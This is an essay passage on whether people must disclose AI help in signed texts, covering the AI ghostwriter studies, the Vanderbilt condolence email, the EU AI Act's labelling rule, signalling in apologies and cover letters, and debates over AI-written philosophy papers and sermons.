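People were putting their names to AI text without mentioning the AI before most of them had heard of ChatGPT. Fiona Draxler and her colleagues named this behavior in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In the paper's first study, 30 people produced postcards from New York, some written alone and others with varying amounts of help from GPT-3. They uploaded each card to a blog and filled in an "author" box. Participants felt little ownership of the AI's cards, but no more than seven of the 30 named it as an author at any level of help.

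The second study replaced the empty box with a list of possible authors that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of 96 participants named the AI. In the closest comparison from the first study, where participants took a card from the AI and couldn't edit it, only seven of 30 did. The samples were different, but it looks as though many people in the first study left the AI out because they didn't think of it as something they could put in the box. Those omissions would then be failure to tell more often than deception.

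Participants also judged cards supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of the 96 credited her or another human ghostwriter. They felt more ownership of the AI's cards than of Sasha's. Some compared the AI to a word processor, which people don't credit either. One participant in the first study thought there was no need to label AI text "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text". Another predicted that people would be offended to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write. Of these two views, only the first is a reason to think that not disclosing AI use is harmless.

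Later research has mostly studied the feeling of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they typed longer prompts. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ownership of the AI-assisted texts 0.85 to 1 point lower. Tailoring the suggestions to a sample of the writer's own prose raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, whereas personalisation had made no difference in Draxler's study.

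Tailoring also increased the share of AI text that people used by five percentage points, so people felt that the text was more their own when more of it came from the AI. An engineer whose software imitates her style might sincerely think she has nothing to disclose, while residents who know her style would have even more reason to think she wrote the letter herself. Neither of these later studies shows whether people who feel more ownership are less likely to mention the AI.

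### A condolence message that named ChatGPT

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. Three days later the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the importance of caring for one another. Two deans and a graduate student signed the message. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), small print at the bottom described it as a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT" and cited the chatbot as a "personal communication", which is how academics cite something a colleague told them.

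Students were angry about the email. Perrotta (2023), in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, quoted one who found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't taken the time to put "genuine thoughts and feelings into words". Another, whose sister attended Michigan State, called the use of ChatGPT disgusting. One of the deans apologised the next day for "poor judgment", and both deans stepped back from their work with the office while the university investigated.

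The students objected that the deans hadn't given the deaths enough attention, not that they had hidden who wrote the email, since a note in it disclosed the use of ChatGPT. The students took that note as evidence of inattention, and disclosure couldn't make the deans sincere if they weren't. The students may have misjudged the deans' feelings, since a grieving person can also struggle for words, but the email gave them little reason to think they had. It mentioned Peabody only once and referred to several "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been one.

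If the signers had left out the note disclosing the AI, the email might have passed as another bland official message. A student Perrotta interviewed said that university administrations release statements like that all the time. The signers were open about using AI and suffered for it, which gives other deans a reason not to disclose it. Evidence on how readers respond to signed messages can help show how much an AI label usually hurts the sender.

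### The European rule for public texts

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text to label it if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

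The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the rule. Under them, a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence doesn't count, even between professionals, and neither do an organisation's internal messages. If the bridge were in the EU, the county would probably have to consider a label for the three sentences on its website, but not for a letter to one worried resident. The rule also wouldn't cover a teacher's feedback or most letters of condolence, which are among the messages where people care most about who wrote them.

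The Commission sets a fairly high standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spelling corrections, a quick approval, an automated check or an editorial policy are not enough. An engineer who checks each claim against the inspection records meets the standard, but one who skims the draft doesn't. A press officer who read every word but knew nothing about bridges would probably also fail.

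If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. A published article would therefore lose the exception if it underwent the kind of late polishing that added two false citations to David Bernstein's brief. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find their name or function and contact details easily. One of the European Commission's examples of text that needs no label closely resembles the bridge notice. It is an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before the responsible agency distributes it.

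Organisations can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission published the final version on 10 June (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content*, 2026). In November, the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to the labelling section, including Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Media companies that already work under editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that names who holds editorial responsibility and describes the review staff and procedures.

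However, they don't have to record each review. This saves a small office a lot of paperwork but makes the exception hard to enforce. A policy alone doesn't satisfy the guidelines, but an authority that doubts whether anyone examined a particular notice may have no other evidence to check.

### Can taking responsibility replace disclosure?

The European rule lets an organisation take responsibility for a text instead of disclosing the AI's part in it. California makes a similar exception for AI-drafted clinical messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A good argument for these exceptions is that if a competent person has checked the bridge and will answer for the claim, it hardly matters to a resident whether the engineer, a deputy or software typed the sentence. Without such a person, a resident who sees an AI label knows to be wary but has nobody to ask.

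This works only if the review happened. A signer may be willing to resign if the bridge collapses without having read the letter. Readers who know the European rule also have a new reason to trust an unlabelled public notice, because they can infer that a person either wrote it or properly reviewed it. An office that publishes unreviewed AI text without a label therefore misleads those readers more than it would have before August.

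Taking responsibility for the words does little to make up for not having written them when readers use them to learn about the person who signed. A student who turns in an A+ paper written by ChatGPT could accept responsibility for every sentence and still deceive her teacher, who is reading it to find out what she can do. An employer may read a cover letter for the same reason. Checking the text carefully doesn't make the signer its author, and authorship is part of what these readers want to know about.

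The engineer could give residents more than a label by adding a line such as "An AI system drafted this letter, and I checked it against my notes from Tuesday's inspection." That would tell them what she did, and they could hold her to it. A similar line would be much harder to write for the apology, because saying that you had checked your regret for accuracy would only make things worse.

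## What is a signed message evidence of once AI may have written it?

Readers learn from what a letter says and from the fact that somebody wrote it. If the engineer's letter says that the bridge passed a load test, residents learn about the test. If the letter is also clear, right about the detour and considerate towards people who live across the river, residents can infer that the engineer writes well, knows the roads and gave those people some thought. She doesn't need to claim any of this, and it would sound odd if she did.

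Apologies inform people mostly in the second way. Anyone can type "I am sorry for the disruption" in two seconds. A page that shows the writer has understood what went wrong, and for whom, might take an hour to write, and people who aren't sorry seldom take that time. The page is evidence in the sense used by the evidence view of testimony, and a reader can use it without taking the writer's word for anything. Economists call such behaviour signalling. As Zhu and Molnar summarise the theory, a signal is more credible the harder it is to send, so a handwritten apology counts for more than a text message. The effort has to put off the insincere more than the sincere, though. If remorseful people were no more willing to write than anyone else, a long letter would show only that the writer had time to write it.

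### An apology in numbers

Suppose a colleague has let you down, and you think there is a 50% chance he is sorry. Suppose also that 80% of people who are sorry would write a careful apology, and so would 20% of people who aren't. Of 200 such colleagues, 100 would be sorry and 80 of them would write, as would 20 of the other 100. So 80 of the 100 careful apologies would come from people who are sorry, and getting one should raise your confidence that he is sorry from 50% to 80%.

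If everyone then gets an AI system that can write a careful apology in a few seconds, the share of sorry people who send one rises to 90%, because some of them had been stuck for words. Among people who aren't sorry, the share rises to 70%. Of the 160 apologies, 90 come from people who are sorry, so getting one should raise your confidence that the sender is sorry to only about 56%.

These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any message. Take the probability of getting the message if the sender has the quality you care about, and divide it by the probability of getting it if he doesn't. The result is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, uses it like this:

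> odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

The AI lowers the ratio from 4 (80/20) to about 1.3 (90/70). A message with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, however well written it is.

The loss is greatest between people who don't know each other well. If you were already 90% sure that an old friend was sorry, his careful apology would make you 97% sure without AI and 92% sure with it. You would also be only 56% sure that a colleague was sorry if he spent the hour and wrote every word himself, unless he could show you that he did. Sending no careful apology still counts against a person. The chance that he is sorry is then 20% without AI and 25% with it, so people still have good reason to send apologies that do them little good.

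AI doesn't necessarily lower the ratio. If it helped people who were sorry but struggled to say so, and hardly anyone else used it, the figures might be 95% and 20%, and an apology would be better evidence than before. Whether AI has made messages weaker evidence is therefore an empirical question.

### Cover letters and petitions

Some of the best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) argue that these letters mainly signaled effort. Workers who spent longer reading the job post and writing their letters tailored them more closely to the job, and effort predicted whether a worker would complete it.

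In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored letter for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million bids from the months before and after. Once the button was available, the link between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer got in touch weakened by 52%. It weakened by about 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so other people's use of AI made even unaided letters less useful as a signal. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool, as you'd expect if it was narrowing the differences that had made the letters informative.

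Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, and the link between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so employers may have replaced the lost information fairly well, at least over the five months after the launch.

Something similar may have happened on the petition site Change.org. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the fact that the United States, Britain and Canada got the site's AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australia did. The tool made the typical petition about 54 words longer, with a more varied vocabulary, and made petitions more alike. Longer petitions with richer vocabularies had tended to do better before the tool arrived, and independent raters thought the new petitions were better written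 and more persuasive. But after the tool arrived, petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment.

Perhaps readers used to take a well-written petition as a sign that someone cared about the cause, and stopped doing so. Or perhaps readers never paid much attention to the writing, but people who worked hard on a petition also worked hard to send it to their neighbours. Either way, good writing used to go along with commitment, and the tool supplied the writing without making people more committed.

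### Apologies and accusations with an AI label

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on what readers conclude about a person's character, which these field studies don't cover. In the first, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. After a community meeting harshly criticised the plan, John sent a text message either apologising for his suggestions or blaming the participant for theirs. Some participants saw a label saying that John had used AI to write parts of the message.

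Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, as in the example above, where 80 / (80 + 20) gave 80%, though ratings on a nine-point scale are only a rough stand-in for probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones.

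The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed all of the apology's value as evidence of warmth. The accusation went from 0.39 to 0.50, so people also took it as weaker evidence of coldness when AI had helped to write it, although this change wasn't statistically significant by itself.

The second experiment added thank-you messages and boasts, and asked 280 people how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale.

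| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Accusation | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies were statistically significant, but the small rises for boasts and accusations were not. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label weakens whatever a message would have shown about the sender, good or bad, rather than simply counting against the sender. Participants' guesses about why John had used AI fit this conclusion. The most common guess was that he needed help finding the words, and very few people took his use of AI as a sign of bad character.

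I think this is roughly right about warmth, but people who saw the label rated John less competent across the four kinds of message, at 4.09 compared with 4.70. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest drop in warmth for boasts and accusations.

ChatGPT had written all of John's messages, so the people who found his unlabelled apology warm were making the mistake that the label prevented. Zhu and Molnar's participants, who also read emails by ChatGPT, made a similar mistake when nobody mentioned AI. Even when told that AI might have written the email, they judged the sender as if the chance were only about 19%. They also guessed that 34% of their friends and close colleagues, and 42% of Americans in general, had ever used AI for messages, which suggests that people are less suspicious of those they know.

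A reader like this still becomes 80% confident after getting an apology that should make her only 56% confident. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, and the experienced ones adjusted most. They could see the letters changing because an average job there attracted about 50 bids, but someone who gets two serious apologies a year sees too few to learn that way.

### Managers and colleagues

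Studies of messages at work give mixed results. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a 2025 survey in which Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals versions of a congratulatory message and told them how much AI had helped. When a supervisor had used a little help, 83% thought the supervisor was sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had used a lot. The share who found the message professional also fell, from 95% to around 70%. People judged their own use of AI more leniently, rating it about the same however much help they had.

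*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, April 2026) reports a different result for one common case. Its 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. They then learned that JT had written it alone, that he had used AI to refine and present his thoughts, or that AI had written it without his help or oversight.

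| JT's trustworthiness out of 7 | JT alone | JT with AI help | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

For the work email, the difference between the first two columns wasn't significant. Participants were also about equally willing to use the information in forming their own opinion whether or not JT had AI help.

The two studies may not conflict. Someone receiving congratulations, like someone receiving an apology, mostly wants to know whether the sender means it. An email arguing for remote work can be useful to someone who doesn't care how JT feels. The help also differed. JT used AI to express his own thoughts, which is closer to the low level of help in the managers study. Neither difference explains why people trusted JT less when he used the same help on social media. Perhaps people expect a post to be spontaneous.

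Sahebi and colleagues also describe a "disclosure paradox". Participants thought it important to disclose AI use (5.4 out of 7) and said, on average, that a disclosure wouldn't make them think worse of a text, yet they trusted JT less when AI was involved. This gives writers a reason not to disclose it. But the question was about using AI to *help* write a text, and participants who read a work email written with AI help trusted it about as much as one written without, so they had predicted their own reaction to that case quite well.

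So if the engineer drafts her own notice about the detour and has an AI tidy it, the label will probably do her little harm, but a label on her letter to a bereaved family could do her a great deal of harm.

### Whether it sounds like her

People who know a writer can also tell from the style whether she wrote something. If a condolence letter has your friend's odd punctuation and her habit of starting sentences mid-thought, that is good evidence that she wrote it herself.

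AI rewriting removes much of this evidence, at least for computers. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) took blog posts, emails and news stories from before generative AI and had AI systems rewrite them to be clearer and more professional. They then tested whether a program trained to recognise writing styles could still identify each author.

When an AI rewrote personal blogs by 50 people, the program's accuracy at identifying the author fell from about 82% to 15%. For emails by 20 people, it fell from 71% to 19%. For news it barely changed, because each journalist covered a particular subject, which the program could use to identify them. Asking the AI to preserve the author's voice didn't help much, and neither did giving the program more text. With a smaller set of 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but with only rewritten posts, accuracy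 leveled off at about half. Correcting the grammar with a conventional tool reduced accuracy far less.

Malik and Awan note that they measured recognition by machines. A close friend, who knows what you'd joke about and what you'd never mention, may recognise you in a rewritten letter when a program can't. Malik and Awan also used small or fairly old AI models, and a newer one might imitate a person better. That would be worse in one respect, because a familiar style would no longer show that the person had written anything.

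In either case the reader has to rely more on the signature. If all of the engineer's letters sound like the same polite software, a letter her AI agent sends while she is asleep won't stand out, and neither will an impostor's.

### Schwitzgebel on evidence about evidence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks readers of an argument need this too, even though they may seem able to judge the argument for themselves. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length from a July 2026 blog post in which he explains why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why journals should reject AI-written papers.

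Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But nobody has time to evaluate every argument, and few people can follow the details outside their own field. Readers therefore need evidence about which texts deserve attention and how far to trust them. Expert authorship is evidence of this kind, as is publication in a good journal. Schwitzgebel holds that expert authorship would be evidence even if an AI system had produced the same words.

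Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why it isn't enough for an expert to read an AI's draft and approve it. The first is that it is easy to keep a word already on the page when it is only roughly right, whereas a writer starting from nothing has to look for the word she wants. The second is that experts are sensitive to things they couldn't list. A philosopher who would have written "suggests" might not notice, when she checks the draft, that it says "shows". Röttger and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the first reason, because the writers in it mostly left the AI's paragraph as it was.

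A commenter on the post, using the name Meme, described asking Claude to complete a half-written paper. When a passage was hard to follow, Meme had no confidence that it made sense or was worth the effort to understand. Meme then realised how much they had always trusted human authors.

Schwitzgebel also claims that human experts think better than language models, but that may not remain true. If AI systems come to write better philosophy than most philosophers, a human author's name on a paper will be a reason to give it lower priority. The evidence from editors is thin. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher and journal editor Kenny Easwaran, who is open to AI-written work in principle, says he suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written, and only one seemed promising enough to send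 to a referee. But he could count only the papers he suspected, and a good AI-written paper might not have made him suspicious.

Other readers objected that the argument doesn't support a rule for journals. Dale Miller pointed out that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. Another commenter replied that published papers vary a lot, and the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee. Eli Alshanetsky worried that nobody can verify human authorship, so a journal that required it would depend on promises and editors' hunches.

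Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. It surely would, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so they need less evidence about its author. Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest where checking is slow and a slightly wrong word can mislead, as in much of philosophy. It applies much less to a letter about a bridge.

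### Text with nobody behind it

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues more broadly that nobody should share AI text as if a person had written it. When we read what someone wrote, we want access to the thinking that produced it. We want to ask what she meant, what else she considered and how sure she is, and to see her change her mind. We also want her to stake some reputation on what she says, so that we can trust her more if she is right and less if she is wrong. In TsviBT's view, AI text offers none of this, and it wouldn't be the testimony of the person sharing it even if AI systems turned out to have minds.

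He also argues on practical grounds that if an AI's draft contains something surprising and you haven't investigated it, you don't know it well enough to publish it. If you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. If the draft contains nothing surprising, there is no reason to publish it. This is good advice for essayists, but it doesn't suit a letter like the county's. Residents want a dull, correct letter saying that the bridge is open, and more interesting wording from the engineer wouldn't help them.

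His point about sources is more serious. If Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, their listener may think he has two witnesses when he has only one, because both relied on Eve. AI drafts can cause the same mistake on a large scale. Suppose two engineers each sign a letter saying that a type of bearing lasts forty years, and each got the figure from the same AI system. A reader who takes this as two experts agreeing will multiply two likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the engineers could have been wrong independently of each other.

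*Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* argues that academics publish mainly to expose their results to criticism, which requires them to explain how they reached those results in a form their peers can question. An author who can't say why a sentence is in the paper will have trouble defending it or learning that it's wrong.

### When a signer's check is enough

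The same reply applies to both arguments. An engineer who has checked and signed an AI's draft can answer questions about it, correct mistakes and lose her standing if the bridge turns out to be unsafe. TsviBT wants all of this from a person who asserts something, and she can provide it without having written a sentence. He concedes part of this when he says that his objection weakens the more someone changes the AI's text. But checking is a better measure than changes, because a draft that was right to begin with may need no changes, and she'll know that only if she checked it.

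Her signature is good evidence because there are drafts she would have refused to sign, not because of the prose. Suppose she signs 95% of the drafts that are correct and 5% of those that aren't. Her signature then has a likelihood ratio of 19, far better than the careful apology had before AI. If she signs everything, the ratio is 1, and readers learn nothing from her signature about whether a draft is correct.

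This only works if she has something to check the draft against, such as the inspection records or her own visit to the bridge. If she believes a sentence only because it sounds right, she'll tend to approve the AI's plausible mistakes. Someone also has to be able to find out if she is wrong, and she has to face consequences when they do. If the bridge closes again after a week, people will see the mistake and hold her responsible. But nobody could show that a vague claim like the county "values its residents" is wrong, so she risks nothing by signing it.

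When two engineers check the bearing figure against separate records, their two signatures are stronger evidence than one, even if the same AI system wrote both letters. So the reply also answers the worry about sources, but only for claims that each signer checked herself.

Readers still need a reason to believe that the check took place. *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (Srivastava, 2025) proposes proof-of-interaction, in which writing software would produce a tamper-proof record that a person had worked on or approved a text, if necessary without revealing what they changed. Every text would then be traceable to at least one accountable person. Srivastava admits that people could fake the edits. A record of someone scrolling through a letter also wouldn't show that she had thought about it, so her history of being right is probably better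 evidence.

The reply only partly answers Schwitzgebel. An author can check that each premise in a paper is true and still miss that the draft uses "shows" where she would have written "suggests". A reader who wants to know whether the premises are true can rely on her check, but one who wants an expert's exact judgement should prefer a text the expert wrote.

A colleague's signed apology is very weak evidence that he is sorry if AI may have written it. He may have read the draft and agreed with every word before signing, but someone who isn't sorry could also spend two minutes reading and signing it. More convincing evidence would be something that people who aren't sorry usually avoid, such as admitting the mistake to your boss or giving up a weekend to fix it. Effort spent on the draft may count for a little, if you can see it. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing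 an AI-drafted cover letter were more likely to get an offer, although they may have taken more trouble over jobs that suited them.

The reply also favours people who already have a reputation to stake. Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation scores when cover letters became less informative, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may make it harder for newcomers to find work. A newly qualified engineer faces a similar problem, because residents have no record to judge her by, and a thoughtful letter used to be one of the few ways she could show them what she was like.

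## Can a preacher give a sermon that an AI wrote?

An engineer who checks an AI-drafted letter against her records gives residents a true statement about the bridge and a person who will answer for it. A priest could also check every passage of scripture in an AI-drafted sermon, make sure the doctrine is sound and agree with all of it. Many believers would still feel that he hadn't done his job, because they expect a preacher to speak from his own faith.

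### Pope Leo's two reasons

On 19 February 2026, while taking questions from the priests of Rome, Pope Leo XIV asked them to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" (Leo XIV, 2026). A homily is the sermon at Mass. The exchange was private, as Mancini (2026) reports in *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*, but the Church has released a transcript, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*.

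He gave two reasons. Muscles waste away if people don't use them, and he thought a priest's intelligence would too. He also said that a homily takes much more than intelligence, because giving a true one means sharing the faith, and AI "will never be able to share the faith". People in a parish want to see their priest's faith and his experience of knowing and loving Jesus Christ.

The point about muscles has nothing to do with assertion. A priest whose mind has weakened from disuse can still believe every word he preaches, just as an engineer who has forgotten long division can vouch for a total from her calculator. The same worry would arise if he copied his homilies from a colleague. Brad East made a stronger version of the argument in Christianity Today in 2023, saying that studying and writing are the core of a minister's work, so software can't free him for his real job by doing them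 for him.

Leo's point about sharing the faith does concern assertion, since it is about what the priest is doing when he speaks, but his argument has a gap as he stated it. AI can't share the faith, but a priest may still be able to share his own faith in words that an AI supplied. On Sundays Catholics usually recite a creed that bishops composed in the fourth century, and nobody thinks this stops them from professing what they believe. Leo needs to add that people listen to a homily partly to find out what this priest has made of the readings, which they can't learn from the creed or from a homily he had no part in.

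### Cameli and McGuire

Louis Cameli, a priest in Chicago, thinks Leo is right but that his argument needs more development. In *Priests: Please, don't let A.I. write your homilies for you*, Cameli (2026) describes a friend who heard a well-organised, apparently accurate homily and felt that AI had written it. Cameli's objection doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. When he asked ChatGPT what he had written about synodality, a Catholic term for the whole church deliberating together, it summarised his work better than he thought he could have.

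Cameli argues that preaching passes on a person, Jesus Christ, from one believer to another. He cites a Dominican motto taken from Thomas Aquinas, *contemplata aliis tradere*, which means roughly to hand on to others what we have contemplated. He calls preaching an "act of intimacy" because a priest who preaches reveals himself at a deep level. He adds that people know, at least intuitively, whether the priest believes what he is saying.

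That last claim is doubtful. Cameli doesn't say whether his friend was right about the homily, and a nervous priest can sound flat while reading something he spent all week on. But the argument doesn't need the claim, because a priest who reveals nothing of himself has failed at what Cameli thinks preaching is, whether or not anyone notices.

The motto also permits more than Cameli's title suggests. If a priest gets an AI draft on Wednesday, prays over it until Sunday, and cuts whatever he can't honestly say, he has contemplated something by the time he preaches.

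Brendan McGuire, a former technology executive who is now a pastor in Los Altos, California, accepts AI help of roughly this kind. He advises both the Vatican and Anthropic on AI ethics. In July 2026, he said on *Preach*, America Media's podcast about homilies, that if a priest speaks without preparing, ChatGPT or Claude will "do a better job than you". He distinguishes a "thin prompt", which produces something generic, from a "deep prompt" built from the preacher's own best homilies. In September he told priests in Los Angeles not to "sit on the sidelines" while AI changes society (Cisneros 2026, *Silicon Valley's Fr. Brendan McGuire tells LA priests to engage with AI*).

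McGuire is probably right about the quality of unprepared homilies. But if people come to see their priest's faith, they may see more of it in ten rambling minutes of his own than in a polished text he first saw that morning. A deep prompt helps, because the draft will draw on things he once thought and meant. Still, he thought about them for other Sundays, and he has to decide whether he means them this week. The prompt also makes the draft sound like him, so parishioners can't tell from the style whether he has made that decision.

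Several critics object that AI doesn't know the congregation. A pastor writing in 9Marks' *The Pastor's Public Ministry and Generative AI* describes going through his membership directory while preparing a sermon on Psalm 16 and considering how the psalm applied to each person's life. Jerusha Neal, who teaches preaching at Duke Divinity School, told Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025) that an AI can't deliver a sermon as an act of love to a congregation it can't truly know. A priest could include his parishioners' troubles in the prompt, but they might reasonably object. He would also have to learn about those troubles first, and by then he would have done much of what the 9Marks pastor did.

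Tanya Rybarczyk raises a different objection in *AI homilies highlight the need to expand preaching roles* (2026). Catholic rules don't let her give the homily at Mass, although she has studied pastoral ministry and feels called to preach. She asks why a priest may use the words of a bot, which isn't ordained either. A defender could answer that the rule only covers who preaches, not who drafts the homily. But then the priest could also preach a text by Rybarczyk, who, unlike the bot, has a faith to share. That still wouldn't satisfy her, because she wants to preach herself.

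### What Protestant clergy do

Many Protestants draw a similar line. Mirante (2026), in *Do You Need a Soul to Preach?*, accepts AI help with research, ideas and structure, but holds that it can't replace the preacher's soul or dependence on the Holy Spirit. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, said in a story on WYSU (2025), a public radio station, that ChatGPT gave her a 900-word sermon in under 30 seconds during a busy week. She thought it was really good, but it also felt wrong.

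Surveys disagree about how many American pastors use AI:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | 1,003 Protestant pastors, by phone, September 2025 | 10% use AI regularly for ministry, 32% are experimenting and 56% don't use it |
| Barna's *New Research* | 442 Protestant pastors, online, December 2025 | 24% write or edit sermons with AI, and 13% don't use AI at all |
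| ChurchTechToday | Church leaders who preach, 2026 | 64% use AI in preparing sermons |

The differences probably come partly from the questions, since preparing a sermon can mean looking up a commentary. An online survey may also reach more pastors who are comfortable with software.

Hartford Institute research on American congregations suggests that people object to AI sermons for reasons beyond a dislike of new technology. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports that the congregations that used AI most were also the most likely to name a limit on it, and that the limit was theological. "Staff and elders use it a lot," one leader wrote, but not for sermons.

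In the Lifeway survey, 55% of pastors shared the concern that God has always spoken through people and AI isn't a person. In the Bible, God also opens the mouth of Balaam's donkey, but that exception does not show that non-humans should preach.

### Borrowed sermons

Preachers have long used other people's sermons. In *On Christian Doctrine*, which he finished in the 420s, Augustine says that men who speak well but can't compose anything deserve no blame if they memorise and deliver what someone wiser has written, "supposing them to do it without deception". In sixteenth-century England, clergy without a licence to preach read from an official book of homilies.

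Augustine also asks whether such borrowing is theft, and answers that God's word belongs to everyone who obeys it. He says the real thief is the man who speaks well but lives badly, because his good words seem to be his own but have nothing to do with his life. By this test, an AI-drafted sermon could be honest if the preacher lives by it and doesn't pretend he composed it.

Everyone in an Elizabethan church knew about the book, but a modern congregation may well assume that its pastor wrote the sermon, so a preacher who keeps quiet about using AI may be pretending that he did. Members of the congregation may also disagree about whether AI help is acceptable. In a Lifeway poll of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers, which Acts Social reports, 44% saw nothing wrong with pastors using AI to prepare sermons and 43% were opposed. Among the pastors Lifeway surveyed, 62% were concerned that people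 who use AI don't disclose it. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Joshua Franklin, a rabbi on Long Island, avoided the problem by telling his congregation that he was about to give a plagiarised sermon. After giving it, he asked them to guess the author and then told them it was ChatGPT.

### A source that doesn't believe

Suppose a preacher delivers a sermon by Augustine one Sunday and one by an AI the next. He believes both and says where he got them. His congregation hears him profess his faith both times. On the first Sunday they also hear from Augustine, a second believer who had found these things to be true. The AI learned from the writings of believers, so its sermon may reflect some of their experience, but nobody can tell whose experience it is or find out how those believers lived.

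This matters most when the preacher contributes little himself. An exhausted preacher who reads Augustine's sermon without taking it in still passes on Augustine's faith, but if he reads the AI's sermon that way, he passes on nobody's. Leo's remark that AI can't share the faith is most convincing in this case.

A human who writes a sermon for someone else may not believe it either. Someone who writes sermons for a subscription service may have lost his faith years ago and kept the job. His sermons would be in much the same position as the AI's, so a congregation that objected to either should probably object to both.

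A more practical problem is that an AI can write first-person stories that never happened to the preacher. Hershael York, a pastor and professor in Kentucky, told the Associated Press that some of the greatest sermons contain anguish, and "I don't think you can get that by proxy" (Fortune, 2023). An AI can write "When my mother was dying, I couldn't pray." Like "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday", that is true only if it happened to the speaker. A preacher borrowing from Augustine would notice that the mother in the story was Augustine's. But a draft written for him comes with stories that already fit, and he may be tempted to keep one as a harmless illustration.

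### The bishop's letter

An essay from the Theopolis Institute on the social philosopher Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy makes a good case that who drafted a text needn't matter. A bishop who signs a letter his secretary drafted is bound by it, although he put almost no effort into it, whereas a scholar may spend years on an anonymous pamphlet that binds nobody. The essay adds that a signer must be able to judge what the text says, so a bishop couldn't sign a letter he couldn't read.

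On this view, a trained preacher can make an AI's sermon his own, as the bishop does with the letter. If he preaches that Christians must put the poor first, parishioners can hold him to it when the parish sets its budget. This seems right about the claims and commitments in a sermon. But if the bishop's letter moves a priest to another parish, the priest has to go even if the bishop felt nothing when he signed it, and nobody would call the letter defective. A sermon about God's mercy from a man who felt nothing and believed none of it would lack what Leo and Cameli think people came for.

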